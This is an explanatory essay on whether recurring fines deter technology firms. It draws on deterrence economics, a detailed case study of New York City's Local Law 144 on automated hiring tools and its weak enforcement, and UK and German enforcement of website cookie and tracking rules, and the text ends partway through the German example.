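# Whether small recurring fines change the behavior of technology firms

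## What recurring fines are and how they are meant to work

A recurring fine is a penalty that an authority charges repeatedly, by the day, week or violation, for as long as a firm keeps breaking a rule. Many technology laws rely on such fines, including New York City's Local Law 144, which covers software that screens job applicants. Each charge is usually small relative to a large company's revenue, but lawmakers expect the pressure to build as the charges repeat. Whether it builds enough to change a firm's behavior depends not only on the amount set by law but also on how often anyone checks for violations, how much the firm earns from the breach, how soon the charges begin and whether anybody collects them. Legislators now face the same question about whether recurring fines will work as they set penalties for companies that build or use AI systems.

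### Kinds of fine

A punitive fine is a sum that an authority charges once for a past breach, and the firm owes it whatever it does next. Cartel fines are an example. The European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, starts from up to 30% of a company's annual sales of the product concerned and multiplies that by the length of the infringement, counted in days. A longer cartel therefore leads to a larger fine, but once the fine is set, the company cannot reduce it by ending the infringement.

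A coercive fine is attached to an order and stops when the firm obeys. In one American railroad strike, a district court set a fine of $25,000 a day on the union, to begin only if the strike was still on at noon the next day, according to a court opinion published by Justia. European Union law calls this kind of fine a periodic penalty payment. Under the EU's Digital Markets Act, which covers the largest online platforms, the European Commission can charge a firm up to 5% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day it fails to comply. Once the firm complies, the Commission may set the final bill below the accumulated total.

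Authorities also differ in whether they fine by the day or by the violation. A daily fine depends only on time, so a week of misusing one customer's data can cost a firm as much as a week of misusing a million customers' data. Per-violation fines increase with the number of separate breaches the authority can prove. The U.S. Supreme Court considered fines of this kind in *Mine Workers v. Bagwell* (1994). A Virginia judge had told a striking miners' union that it would be fined $100,000 for each future violent breach of an injunction and $20,000 for each nonviolent one. The judge then found more than 400 breaches, and the fines passed $64 million.

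The Virginia judge called these fines coercive, because the union could avoid them by obeying. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed. A party under a daily fine can end it by doing what the order requires, whereas the union had no way to undo a charge once it had committed the breach. It could avoid the fines only in the sense that anyone can avoid a criminal fine by keeping the law. The Court therefore classed them as criminal and required a jury trial. So a fine can recur without being coercive, and the label decides which procedure an authority must follow before it collects. (The ruling covers contempt of court. Where a legislature has labelled a penalty civil, the Court generally defers.)

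Many laws also set a turnover-based cap, which limits a fine to a percentage of the firm's revenue. The Digital Markets Act caps a first punitive fine at 10% of the firm's worldwide turnover in the preceding year.

### The basic calculation

The standard account of why a fine should work comes from economics. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, treated an offence as an ordinary choice: people break a rule when they expect to do better that way than by putting their time and resources to some other use. Becker wrote the expected benefit of an offence as

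EU = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

where p is the probability of conviction, Y the income from the offence, f the punishment in money terms and U the offender's utility, or satisfaction, from a given income. A firm that weighs only money and does not mind risk values every dollar alike, so the expression shrinks to Y − p × f. Such a firm breaks the rule when Y is larger than p × f, and complies when p × f is larger than Y.

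Only the product of p and f matters to a firm like this. Becker concluded that a government could catch very few offenders, fine them enormously and deter just as well, since catching offenders is expensive and raising a fine costs society almost nothing. In *Law, Public Enforcement of*, a survey of the economics of enforcement, Polinsky and Shavell (2008) give the rule for a fixed detection probability as a fine of h/p, the harm divided by the chance of detection. If the harm is $20,000 and the chance of detection is one in ten, the fine should be $200,000. They also list reasons to stop short of enormous fines, including that people dislike risk and regard huge penalties for minor harms as unfair. With small recurring fines, f is low, so only a high p can keep the product above the gain.

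For a recurring fine, the firm can make the same comparison for each day of breach. Let b be the gain from one day of breach, f the daily fine and p the detection probability, here the chance that the regulator finds and penalizes that day's breach. The firm complies if

p × f > b

Take an invented firm that gains $20,000 a day by ignoring a rule and faces a fine of $50,000 a day.

| Detection probability | Expected fine per day | Expected profit from a day of breach |
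|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50,000 | −$30,000 |
| 0.4 | $20,000 | $0 |
| 0.1 | $5,000 | $15,000 |

The fine is two and a half times the gain, but it does not deter the firm when the probability of detection is 0.1. To deter the firm, the regulator would have to penalize more than 40% of the days of breach, or the legislature would have to raise the fine above $200,000 a day.

Mistakes by the regulator weaken the fine further. Suppose it wrongly clears a share εA of the guilty firms it examines and wrongly penalizes a share εC of the innocent ones. From the reasoning in Polinsky and Shavell, the condition for compliance becomes (1 − εA − εC) × p × f > b. Wrongful penalties reduce deterrence as much as wrongful acquittals, because a firm that may be fined even if it obeys gains less by obeying. If both error rates are 10%, the $50,000 fine deters no better than an error-free fine of $40,000, even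 at p = 1.

Whether a fine is small depends on how much the firm gains from the breach. A fine of $50,000 a day is a heavy penalty for the invented firm if it is sure of being caught. For a firm that gains $2 million a day from the same breach, the fine is 2.5% of the gain, and the firm may treat it as a price. Revenue is a poor guide to which case applies. If a company has revenue of $365 million a year, or $1 million a day, a cap of 5% of daily revenue comes to $50,000. That would be more than enough to deter a breach that gains the company $20,000 a day, but not one that gains it $100,000.

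### What delay does to the sum

The daily comparison leaves out the time before the fines begin. A coercive fine starts only after the regulator has noticed the breach, opened a case, heard the firm and issued an order. Under the Digital Markets Act, the Commission aims to decide within 12 months of opening proceedings, and it then gives the firm a deadline for stopping. If the case against the invented firm takes 400 days, the regulator is watching from day 401 and p is close to 1. The $50,000 daily fine then outweighs the $20,000 daily gain, so the firm obeys at once. It pays no fine and keeps the 400 × $20,000 = $8 million it gained during the case.

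The coercive fine ended the breach but gave the firm no reason to avoid it in the first place. If the authority could also charge for the past days, the bill on day 400 would be $20 million, and a firm sure of detection would have complied from the start. A firm that saw only a one in ten chance of detection would expect a bill of $2 million against its $8 million gain, and the breach would be profitable again. The Commission can strengthen deterrence by adding a punitive fine to the decision that contains the order. But delay somewhat weakens even a fine that is eventually imposed, because, as Nagin notes in *Deterrence*, a review of research on crime, putting off a payment always favors the person who owes it.

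### Which firms a fine deters

Specific deterrence is a penalty's effect on the firm that receives it, and general deterrence is its effect on other firms that learn of it. The European Commission gives both as the purpose of its antitrust fines. A daily fine under an order mainly affects the firm that the order names. Its effect on other firms depends on what they infer from it, and from the example above they might infer that they have more than a year before any charge begins.

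Both kinds of deterrence occur among firms. *The Effectiveness of Environmental Monitoring and Enforcement* (Gray and Shimshack, 2011) reviews research mostly on the US Environmental Protection Agency and its state counterparts, and finds that monitoring and enforcement substantially reduced later violations at the targeted firm and at other facilities. But punishment does not always deter the person punished. Nagin reports that prison, compared with non-custodial sentences, has no effect on later offending or slightly increases it.

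### Certainty and severity

In the formula, doubling p has the same effect as doubling f, but research on crime suggests that the certainty of being caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment. *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), the US National Institute of Justice's summary of Nagin's 2013 essay, describes the certainty of being caught as "a vastly more powerful deterrent than the punishment". Tyler (2025), in *Perceptual Deterrence*, ranks likelihood first, speed second and severity last.

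Nagin's *Deterrence* narrows the claim to the certainty of apprehension, based partly on five studies of harsher punishment. Under California's three-strikes law, people with two strikes, who faced 25 years or more in prison for a third, had arrest rates about 20% lower than comparable people with one strike. In Richmond, Virginia, far longer sentences for gun crimes had no apparent effect. Two studies of young people reaching the age when they would be tried in adult courts and punished much more harshly found no convincing drop in offending. The fifth study, the closest to the subject of fines, was a randomized trial with people who had not paid court-ordered fines. The imminent threat of even a short jail stay gave them a powerful incentive to pay. Nagin infers that a consequence has to hurt to deter, but that each further increase in severity adds less deterrence.

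It is less clear why the certainty of punishment should deter more than its severity. In Becker's model, certainty matters more only if offenders like risk. If the probability of punishment rises and the fine falls by the same percentage, the expected fine stays the same but the outcome becomes less risky, which deters only those who like risk. That is an odd assumption to make about a large company. Nagin's explanation suits firms better. Being caught brings informal consequences, such as lost standing, and these may depend little on the size of the formal penalty.

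Still, evidence about prison terms may not apply to corporate fines. *Certainty of Punishment* also describes the evidence comparing certainty with severity as more mixed than the evidence that each deters. A fine that is too low won't deter a firm, even if the firm is certain to pay it. The invented firm, for example, would pay a fine of $5,000 a day and carry on.

### Where the money-only model fails

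Real firms depart from the formula in both directions. Some break rules even when obeying would be more profitable. A company that doesn't know about a law can't take its fines into account, and Polinsky and Shavell point out that firms respond to the perceived probability and size of a penalty rather than the actual ones. If a regulator doubles its inspections, firms may not notice for some time.

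The person who makes a decision may also not bear the fine that results from it. A manager whose promotion depends on launching a product this quarter may accept a risk that falls on shareholders next year. In the simplest version of the theory, a firm that faces the right fine prevents this through contracts and supervision. But a firm can punish its employees only financially, and an employee's assets may be far smaller than the harm the employee can cause. Polinsky and Shavell argue that the threat of jail for individuals may be worth having in such cases, even if the firm can afford the fine.

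Other firms obey even when the fine is too small or too unlikely to justify the cost of complying. One reason is fear for their reputation. Simpson, Rorie and colleagues (2014), in *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, suggest that what researchers take to be the deterrent effect of prosecution may come from the damage to a company's name. People also obey out of duty, guilt and fear of disapproval. Polinsky and Shavell treat such norms as a partial substitute for enforcement, though a weak one where the private gain is large or nobody would see the breach. Shimshack's survey *Environmental Enforcement and Compliance*, which draws on environmental, tax and safety enforcement, likewise concludes that deterrence is real but cannot explain all the behavior observed.

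### What would count as evidence

Firms obey or disobey the law for many reasons, so a high compliance rate proves little about the effect of a fine. To measure that effect, researchers need to know what the same firms would have done without the fine. They usually estimate this by looking at similar firms that the law does not cover, or at firms in a place that adopted the law later.

If a fine changed a firm's conduct, the change must have come after the fine, or after the firm learned that it was coming. But that order doesn't prove that the fine caused the change. Regulators tend to fine firms at their worst moments, and some of those firms would have improved anyway. Regulators may also enforce hardest where breaches are most common, so that more fines go together with more breaches even when the fines work. Nagin describes this problem in the crime research of the 1960s and 1970s, which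 could not separate the effect of punishment on crime from the effect of crime on punishment.

Studies of fines also have to measure how firms behave. The number of fines issued measures the regulator's activity, and it may fall because firms have started to obey or because nobody is checking. Recorded violations have the same weakness to a lesser degree, since someone has to discover them. Environmental researchers can avoid this problem by measuring pollution itself. Shimshack and Ward (2005) linked fines to firms' later polluting behavior, and Gray and Shimshack found that enforcement reduced emissions as well as violations. The equivalent for technology firms would be to check the product directly, for example by testing whether a website places tracking files on a visitor's device before the visitor agrees.

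Simpson and colleagues pooled studies of legal measures against corporate crime and found no consistent deterrent effect of punitive sanctions. In ten estimates that compared companies at a single point in time, the average correlation between sanctions and lower offending was 0.083, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.02 to 0.18. In two estimates that followed companies over time, the average was −0.053, meaning sanctions were associated with slightly more offending. Neither average is statistically distinguishable from zero. Studies without experiments or statistical controls tended to show stronger deterrence, so weak methods probably overstate the effect of fines.

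Combinations of measures did better, with six company-level estimates for mixed sanctions averaging 0.114 (interval 0.01 to 0.22). *What Works* (Schell-Busey, 2016), a later analysis of 58 studies, again found a consistent effect only for combinations. Among single measures, only regulatory policy, which includes inspections, deterred companies, but not in every type of study.

These results are much weaker than those Gray and Shimshack report. Nearly half of the effects that Simpson and colleagues coded concerned environmental offences, so subject matter cannot fully explain the difference. A likelier explanation is that Gray and Shimshack assessed monitoring and penalties together, while Simpson and colleagues assessed punitive sanctions separately. If so, the stronger results apply to fines combined with inspections, and there is little evidence that fines work on their own.

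## New York's hiring-algorithm law: daily fines with little detection

If fines deter firms mainly when combined with inspections, daily fines with very little inspection should achieve little. New York City's Local Law 144 comes close to that case. Since July 5, 2023, the city has been able to fine employers up to $1,500 a day for screening candidates with software that no independent auditor has tested for race and sex bias. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. Few employers have published the audits it requires, and critics have dismissed it as ineffective. But the city has imposed few fines, if any, so it is harder to show that the fines failed than critics suggest.

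### Which tools the law covers

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) applies to software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to give people a score, classification or recommendation, when an employer uses that output "to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making" in hiring or promotion. Under the department's rules, an employer meets this condition only if it relies on the output alone, weighs it more heavily than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion drawn from other factors, including human judgment.

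An employer's duties under the law depend as much on how it uses hiring software as on the software itself. If two companies rent the same résumé-scoring program, the law covers the one that bases 40% of its decision on the score and 30% each on work experience and a written test, but not the one that weights all three equally. Wright and colleagues (2024) make this point in *Null Compliance*, a study of how employers responded to the law, and add that nobody has a formal way to challenge an employer's own view of whether it is covered.

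The law also usually covers a job only if it is attached to an office in the city, though the job can be remote. It protects employees under consideration for promotion, but outsiders only if they have applied for a specific position, so an employer can run the same software over old résumés to decide whom to invite to apply without any audit. The duties fall only on employers and employment agencies, although most employers lease their tools from vendors, who hold the training data and the details of how the model works.

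### What a covered employer has to do

The employer needs a bias audit before it first uses the tool and a new one every year. The auditor cannot have helped to build, sell or use the tool, or have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor works out the selection rate for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two, and then compares the groups:

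impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

In a worked example from the City of New York, a tool selects 667 of 1,390 men (48%) and 555 of 1,181 women (47%), so the impact ratio for women is 0.979. Among groups defined by both sex and race or ethnicity, the lowest ratio is 0.789, for Native American and Alaska Native women, 7 of 17 of whom were selected. If a tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median.

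The employer must then post a summary of the results and the date it began using the tool on the jobs section of its website, and leave both there for at least six months after it last uses the tool. It must also tell candidates who live in the city, at least ten business days in advance, that it will use the tool and which qualifications or characteristics the tool will assess. It can do this through a general notice on the jobs page, in the job posting, or by mail or email. Candidates can ask for a different selection process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one.

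Local Law 144 doesn't require employers to act on audit results. An employer whose audit shows a large gap between groups can publish it and keep using the tool, though other laws against discrimination still apply. Because the law requires only testing and disclosure, the typical breach is a missing document, which affects how breaches are detected.

### How the fine adds up

An employer owes up to $500 for its first violation and any others on the same day, and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Each day it uses a tool unlawfully is a separate violation, as is each failure to give a candidate or employee a notice.

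The fine recurs but is not coercive. In principle, the city can fine an employer for days that have already passed, so the employer would not keep the gains it made while the city prepared its case.

For one violation a day, Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at

365 × $1,500 = $547,500 a year

(The exact maximum is $546,500, because the fine for the first day is at most $500.) Assuming a 1% chance of detection, the expected fine is 0.01 × $547,500 = $5,475. For a hypothetical employer that saves $50,000 a year by skipping the audit, even the maximum fine would make complying worthwhile only if the chance of detection were above 9%.

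The maximum fine is uncertain because the law does not define what counts as one violation. Wright and colleagues note that the text leaves it unclear whether the city should count by system, applicant or job posting. The wording on notices suggests counting each person, but the wording on audits mentions only days of use. For an employer with three unaudited tools, ten job postings open all year and 10,000 applicants who did not receive the required notice, at $1,500 a violation, the highest possible total would be 27 times the lowest.

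| What counts as one violation | Maximum for a year | Expected fine at 1% detection |
|---|---|---|
| Each day | $547,500 | $5,475 |
| Each tool, each day | $1,642,500 | $16,425 |
| Each job posting, each day | $5,475,000 | $54,750 |
| Each applicant without a notice | $15,000,000 | $150,000 |

The rate could also be lower than $1,500. In 2022 the department proposed a schedule of $375 for a first violation, $1,350 for a second and $1,500 after that. The proposal defined a second violation as one within two years of an earlier guilty plea, adverse decision or settlement. On a literal reading, an employer in its first case would owe $375 a day, or about $137,000 for a full year, and the higher rates would apply only in later cases. An employer estimating its risk would therefore have to guess the rate, the unit and the chance of getting caught.

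### What outsiders found on employers' websites

About five months after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators act as job seekers and search the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and notices. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%). The month the study came out, Maurer (2024) reported in *New York City AI Law Is a Bust* that employers appeared to be "largely ignoring" the law.

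That conclusion doesn't follow from the missing audits. Wright and colleagues list seven situations in which a searcher could come away with nothing:

1. The employer doesn't use a covered kind of tool.
2. It uses one but has never heard of the law.
3. It uses one and has decided that the law doesn't apply to it.
4. It accepts that the law applies and is still looking for an auditor, or waiting for one.
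5. It has an audit and is keeping it private to limit its legal risk.
6. It has an audit and sends its notices by email or post, where a visitor to the website can't see them.
7. It has posted the audit or the notice somewhere hard to find.

Some of these employers obey the law and some break it. An employer with no tool has no duty under the law, while one that hides its finished audit and keeps using the tool is clearly breaking it. An employer that believes the law doesn't cover it may be right or wrong, depending on how much weight its recruiters give the tool's score. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where outsiders cannot tell whether a firm that discloses nothing is breaking the law or isn't covered by it.

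About 5% of the 391 employers posted an audit, but the compliance rate is unknown because nobody knows how many of them had to comply. If one in ten used a covered tool, 39 employers owed an audit and the 18 who posted one make up 46%. If half did, the figure falls to 9%. Anywhere from none to all of the other 373 could be in violation, so the study is consistent with a violation rate from zero to 95% of all 391 employers, assuming the 18 published audits were adequate.

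*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results from a much longer search. The researchers spent hundreds of hours over about 18 months looking for every audit published under the law, and by early November 2024 they had found 44 reports covering 116 audits. As far as they could tell, the city keeps no public collection of the reports, so they searched careers pages, privacy policies and auditors' websites. Employers, vendors and auditors had all posted reports, so the number of reports is not a count of compliant employers.

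Gerchick and colleagues found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, or around ten companies. They compare this with an industry report that more than 98% of the Fortune 500 use applicant tracking software. The 98% is at best a ceiling on how many of these companies the law might cover. Gerchick and colleagues say such software often includes automated scoring or ranking. But a company needs no audit if it uses the software only to store applications and schedule interviews, or if its recruiters treat the score as one factor among several of equal weight.

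The researchers also found that some employers and auditors had erased old audits by posting new ones at the same web address. One report disappeared from its website before the researchers had saved a proper copy. This makes daily fines harder to impose, because to charge an employer for 200 days of breach, the city has to establish what was missing on those days, and the website may no longer show it.

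### Why publishing can cost more than the fine

Most of the results that employers published were favorable. Gerchick and colleagues report that the earlier study collected 386 impact ratios, 96% of them above 0.8. That threshold comes from the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission uses to spot possible discrimination. The agency generally treats a group's selection rate below 80% of the highest group's as evidence of adverse impact.

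Hiring tools may be that even-handed, but employers with bad results can also decline to publish them, and Wright and colleagues suggest that this discretion may account for the pattern. Missing data may also make the tools look fairer than they are. When Gerchick and colleagues considered the applicants whose race or sex the audits did not record, they found that many tools could be violating the four-fifths rule.

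An employer with an unfavorable audit has a strong reason to keep it private. Local Law 144 does not penalize bias, but federal law can, and no federal agency has promised to protect employers that publish audits under a local law. Wright and colleagues argue that a federal case or private lawsuit could cost far more than the $547,500 maximum, which gives employers a strong incentive not to find out how their tools perform.

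An employer that breaks the law saves the auditor's fee and may also lower its risk of losing a discrimination claim. Suppose it suspects that its impact ratio is 0.7 and believes that publishing the figure would add a 20% chance of losing a $5 million claim. Publishing would then cost it an expected $1 million, almost twice the one-violation maximum. The employer would stay silent even if the city were certain to fine it for every day of the year. To change that decision, the city would need a larger fine or a broader reading of what counts as one violation, as well as a higher chance of detection.

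Nobody knows how often employers reason like this. Wright and colleagues describe one federal settlement over hiring software, from 2023, but it involved a system that automatically rejected all older applicants, a much cruder case than a mediocre ratio in a published audit. The argument describes the incentives plausibly, and employers' lawyers would certainly notice them, but nobody has shown that it explains the missing audits.

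Employers can also avoid the risk legally by giving a human more say, so that the tool falls outside the law's definition, or by no longer using the tool. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) quotes an employment lawyer, Michael Schulman, who had heard from people that they were giving up AI tools they had previously used. This is hearsay from one lawyer, but it suggests that the law changed some employers' conduct before the city had penalized anyone. A search for audits would miss this change, because an employer that has dropped its tool discloses nothing.

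### How the city looked for breaches

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits state and local agencies, published a review of the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The auditors called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

The clearest evidence comes from 32 companies whose published audits the department had checked. The department found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that these concerned the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the public posting.

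If all 17 were real breaches, the department missed about 94% of the violations in documents it had chosen to examine. With a 6% chance of detection, the maximum fine for one violation becomes an expected fine of a little over $30,000 a year, and only for an employer the department has checked. But the Comptroller called the problems potential, and the department has not accepted that they were violations. The 17 are also problems, not companies, so they don't show that half of the 32 companies broke the law.

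The way the department chose the 32 companies matters more than the error rate. According to Timko and Schmidt, the department took them from publications by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union that listed companies with published bias audits, so the review covered only companies that had posted one. An employer was therefore safer posting nothing, which kept it off the list, than posting a flawed audit that an official might read.

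That left complaints as the main way to catch silent employers, and hardly anyone complained. In September 2024 a spokesperson for the department told Columbia News Service that it had received no complaints. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a compliance guide from RiskTemplate, reports two over the two years of the Comptroller's review. The guide is not an authoritative source, but its figure is consistent with *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026), which reports "very few" complaints.

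The city's telephone hotline, 311, was part of the problem. The Comptroller's staff called it posing as people with complaints about hiring tools, and 75% of their calls never reached the department. The sample was small. RiskTemplate reports 12 calls, three of which got through. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer.

But a working hotline would probably not have produced many more complaints, judging by how readily people complain to the same department about other things. It received 436 complaints about sick leave in 2024 (citymeetings.nyc, *Paid Safe and Sick Leave complaint statistics for 2024*, 2025) and 206 about its work-schedule law (citymeetings.nyc, *Fair Workweek complaint statistics for recent years*, 2025). A newer law on apartment brokers' fees drew more than 2,000 complaints and inquiries in its first year (The Real Deal, *FARE Act generates thousands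 of complaints, tenant refunds in first year*, 2026).

A rejected job applicant usually has no idea whether software played any part in the decision, whereas a tenant can see an unlawful fee on the bill and a worker knows when an employer refuses sick pay. The required notice would tell applicants, so an employer that illegally withholds it also keeps them from learning that they have grounds to complain.

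According to Timko and Schmidt, the Comptroller found that the department could look for breaches without waiting for complaints but rarely did. Wright and colleagues, by contrast, describe the law as giving the department no proactive powers of investigation. The Comptroller's auditors suggested leads, such as federal discrimination cases involving hiring software, and found that the department had largely ignored its own formal investigative procedures and the technical help available from the city's technology office.

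It is less certain whether the city ever imposed a fine. Columbia News Service reported that it had brought no enforcement actions by September 2024. For the period to June 2025, Timko and Schmidt describe enforcement actions as "rare and insufficiently detailed", with no follow-up to check that employers had fixed the problem. Those actions could include a warning or even a small penalty, but neither they nor DLA Piper nor Cunningham and Witt name an employer that paid anything. General deterrence depends on other employers learning from fines, and they could hardly have learned from any this obscure.

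### What the department promised

The department told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. But an absence of complaints doesn't show that employers obeyed the law, because applicants had no means of complaining. Null compliance also means that critics can't infer mass violation from missing audits.

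The department agreed to adopt ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better tracking, staff training, checks on whether employers renew their audits each year, and more use of interviews and software demonstrations. According to Timko and Schmidt, it refused to research why there were so few complaints or to set up a process for finding breaches without relying on complaints. It also declined to fully investigate the potential violations the auditors had identified, though it might look at some.

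The promised reforms should affect employers that have published an audit or been reported. An employer that has published no audit, and whose applicants don't know enough to complain, faces much the same risk as before. The department rejected the changes that would have most increased the chance of catching such an employer.

### New leadership in 2026

The department has since enforced other laws more aggressively. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a client alert from the law firm WilmerHale, describes the first ten months of Commissioner Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. Mayor Zohran Mamdani has given the department more money and staff, and it has a new Research and Analytics Division for complex investigations. WilmerHale lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities and advises companies to inventory their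 automated hiring tools.

The new division's best-known result so far is in wage enforcement, where, according to Law360's *NYC Data Chief On $131M DoorDash Wage Deal, New Division*, it helped recover $131.5 million from DoorDash for its food delivery workers. The same article reports that the division's head plans to use data analysis to strengthen wage and hour enforcement. Law360's *NYC Hits Walgreens, 3 Others With $2.3M In Worker Pay Fines* reports that the department also obtained more than $2.3 million from Walgreens and three other companies under its scheduling and leave laws.

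No comparable case under Local Law 144 is publicly known. In August 2026 Cunningham and Witt still described enforcement of the law as quiet, and warned employers not to mistake that for safety. Their warning is reasonable, because a department with analysts and a larger budget could start checking hiring tools at any time. But an employer that judged its risk by what had happened to others would have seen little reason to worry.

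The small size of the fine may help explain the lack of enforcement. The department had about 40 enforcement attorneys in early 2026, 18 of them on worker protection, according to Hearing Hearings, an unofficial record of city hearings. To match what it recovered from DoorDash, the city would have to collect the maximum fine for one violation, for a full year, from 240 employers. It would have to prove each case separately, with technical evidence about how much weight recruiters gave a score. A department that measures its success by the money it returns to workers has little reason to choose such cases. Becker's formula treats the fine and the probability of detection as separate, but a regulator with limited staff may look hardest where the penalties are largest. A small fine would then weaken deterrence both by costing offenders little and by giving the regulator little reason to look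 for them.

### What it would take to test the fine

The shortage of published audits is consistent with the prediction that employers will ignore a fine they don't expect to pay, but it is equally consistent with other explanations, including a narrow definition that leaves most employers outside the law. Even if violations are common, that is little evidence that $1,500 a day is too low, because with a detection probability near zero, a fine of $15,000 a day would have done hardly any better. Nor is it evidence that fines fail once a regulator imposes them, since the city rarely or never did.

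The law led some employers to commission and publish audits, and apparently led others to stop using their hiring algorithms, though no fine is known to have prompted either response. These employers may have acted on legal advice, to protect their reputations, or simply to obey the law, or they may have overestimated the risk of enforcement. We can't tell which without a comparison group.

A proper test would begin with a list of employers that use covered tools, which the department could compile from vendors' customer records or through the commissioner's subpoena power. The department would then publicly fine some of the violators, and researchers would track whether those employers complied and whether others on the list began to post audits. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how automated hiring tools and other algorithms affect employees, which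 could supply part of that list if it records who uses them. According to Cunningham and Witt, a Connecticut disclosure law modeled partly on New York's takes effect on October 1, 2027, so researchers still have time to record what employers there disclose before the law requires it. Website tracking is much easier to check from the outside, and the UK's data protection regulator has done so.

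## Website tracking rules: what checking and warnings achieve

Evidence that a website has broken tracking rules arrives in the visitor's own browser, whereas New York's officials could rarely tell from the outside whether an employer had broken the hiring law. Regulators and researchers have therefore been able to check thousands of websites, write to the owners and see what they did next. Nearly all the large British sites that failed the UK regulator's check changed after it contacted them, and very few waited for a formal notice. In a German experiment, simply telling owners about a problem worked better than citing the law, which worked better than mentioning a fine.

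### What the rules require and how software checks them

A cookie is a small file that a website stores on a visitor's device. Some cookies keep a login or a shopping basket working. Others let advertising companies recognize the same person across websites and build a profile of their interests. Under the EU's ePrivacy Directive, a site needs consent before it stores any cookie it could work without. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in May 2018, adds that consent must be freely given. Many European regulators take this to mean that refusing must be as easy as accepting. GDPR fines can reach €20 million or 4% of a firm's worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. The UK kept much the same rules when it left the EU.

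Software can test for these breaches without the website owner's cooperation. An automated browser opens the page and, without clicking anything, records each cookie and each connection to another company. Any advertising cookie recorded at this stage was set without consent. Other software checks whether the banner has a reject button. In *Comparing Large-Scale Privacy and Security Notifications*, Utz, Michels and colleagues (2023) checked about 159,000 websites daily for two months.

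Utz and colleagues checked samples of 250 flagged sites by hand and found that the software was wrong about 0.4% of those flagged for a missing privacy policy and 6.8% of those flagged for tracking before consent. Reject buttons are harder to recognize. *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance* (Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues, 2026) used a tool that is correct for 91.5% of the banners it flags but misses about a third of the banners that lack a reject button. A regulator can tolerate such errors in a warning letter because the site's owner can reply, but a person has to check the site before the regulator issues a fine.

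### The UK regulator's check of 1,000 websites

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces these rules in the UK, tested whether the country's 1,000 most used websites stored advertising cookies before the visitor had made a choice, whether rejecting them was as easy as accepting them, and whether the sites placed any without consent. According to the ICO (2025), 415 sites passed without any intervention. The ICO wrote to the operators of sites that failed and opened investigations where the letters changed nothing. In 17 cases it issued a preliminary enforcement notice, which warns the operator that a formal order may follow.

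By December 2025, 564 of the 585 failing sites had changed enough to pass. The ICO was still pursuing the other 21 in January 2026, according to its *Our action on cookies gives 40 million people greater control online* (2026). It issued only 17 notices and reported no fines, so at least 547 of the 564 sites changed without receiving a notice.

A warning letter doesn't change the size of the fine, but the operator learns from it that the regulator has already found the breach. The operator's estimate of the probability of detection therefore rises from a low value to nearly 1. If the possible fine exceeds the gain from the breach, that should be enough to make the operator comply.

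The share of sites passing the ICO's tests rose from 41.5% to 97.9%. Reject buttons were already spreading across Europe, though no trend elsewhere in Europe was nearly as steep. The ICO had no control group, so nobody knows how many of the 564 sites would have changed anyway. The ICO also designed and ran the tests, and it reported the result against its own target. A pass means only that a site met the three checks when the ICO last tested it, and the ICO has promised to keep testing in case sites return to their old practices.

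The fix was also easy, because an operator can usually add a reject button by changing a setting in its banner software, although it then loses some advertising income from visitors who refuse. The ICO had also approached the companies that supply this software to nearly 80% of the top 500 sites, and it reports that they changed their products so that banners comply by default. Some of the 564 improvements may therefore reflect a few decisions by suppliers. Operators may also have been anticipating larger fines. Rijo (2026), in *Data (Use and Access) Act*, reports that a UK law passed in 2025 raises the maximum fine under the cookie rules 35-fold.

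Websites that never got a letter may have changed much less. Researchers at Swansea University audited all 624 gambling websites licensed in Britain. *86% of UK gambling sites are breaking data privacy law* (The News International, 2026) reports that 86% had at least one breach involving their consent banners. About 24% gave visitors no way to refuse tracking. *Just 14% of UK Gambling Sites Are GDPR Compliant on Cookies* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that the audit also counted manipulative design, so the 86% is not comparable with the 2% of sites that failed the ICO's final check. But a banner with no way to refuse would also fail the ICO's tests, so any general deterrent effect of the campaign had not reached about a quarter of this industry.

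The ICO has a worse record on complaints than on checks. Critics have accused it of ignoring thousands of data protection complaints, according to Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints* (2026). A regulator can police cookies without complaints because software does most of the checking, but it is less able to do without them when the conduct is inside a company. *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026) reports the ICO's claim that ten AI developers have changed their data practices, but nobody can confirm that by loading a web page.

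### What mentioning a fine adds to a warning

The ICO had no control group, but an experiment can include one. In *Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web*, Maass, Stöver and colleagues (2020) checked how German websites used Google Analytics, a tool for measuring a site's traffic. The tool has a setting that shortens each visitor's IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection, before Google stores it. A German court had ruled that leaving this setting off broke the law. The researchers scanned about 1.3 million sites and found that 12.7% used Google Analytics with the setting off.

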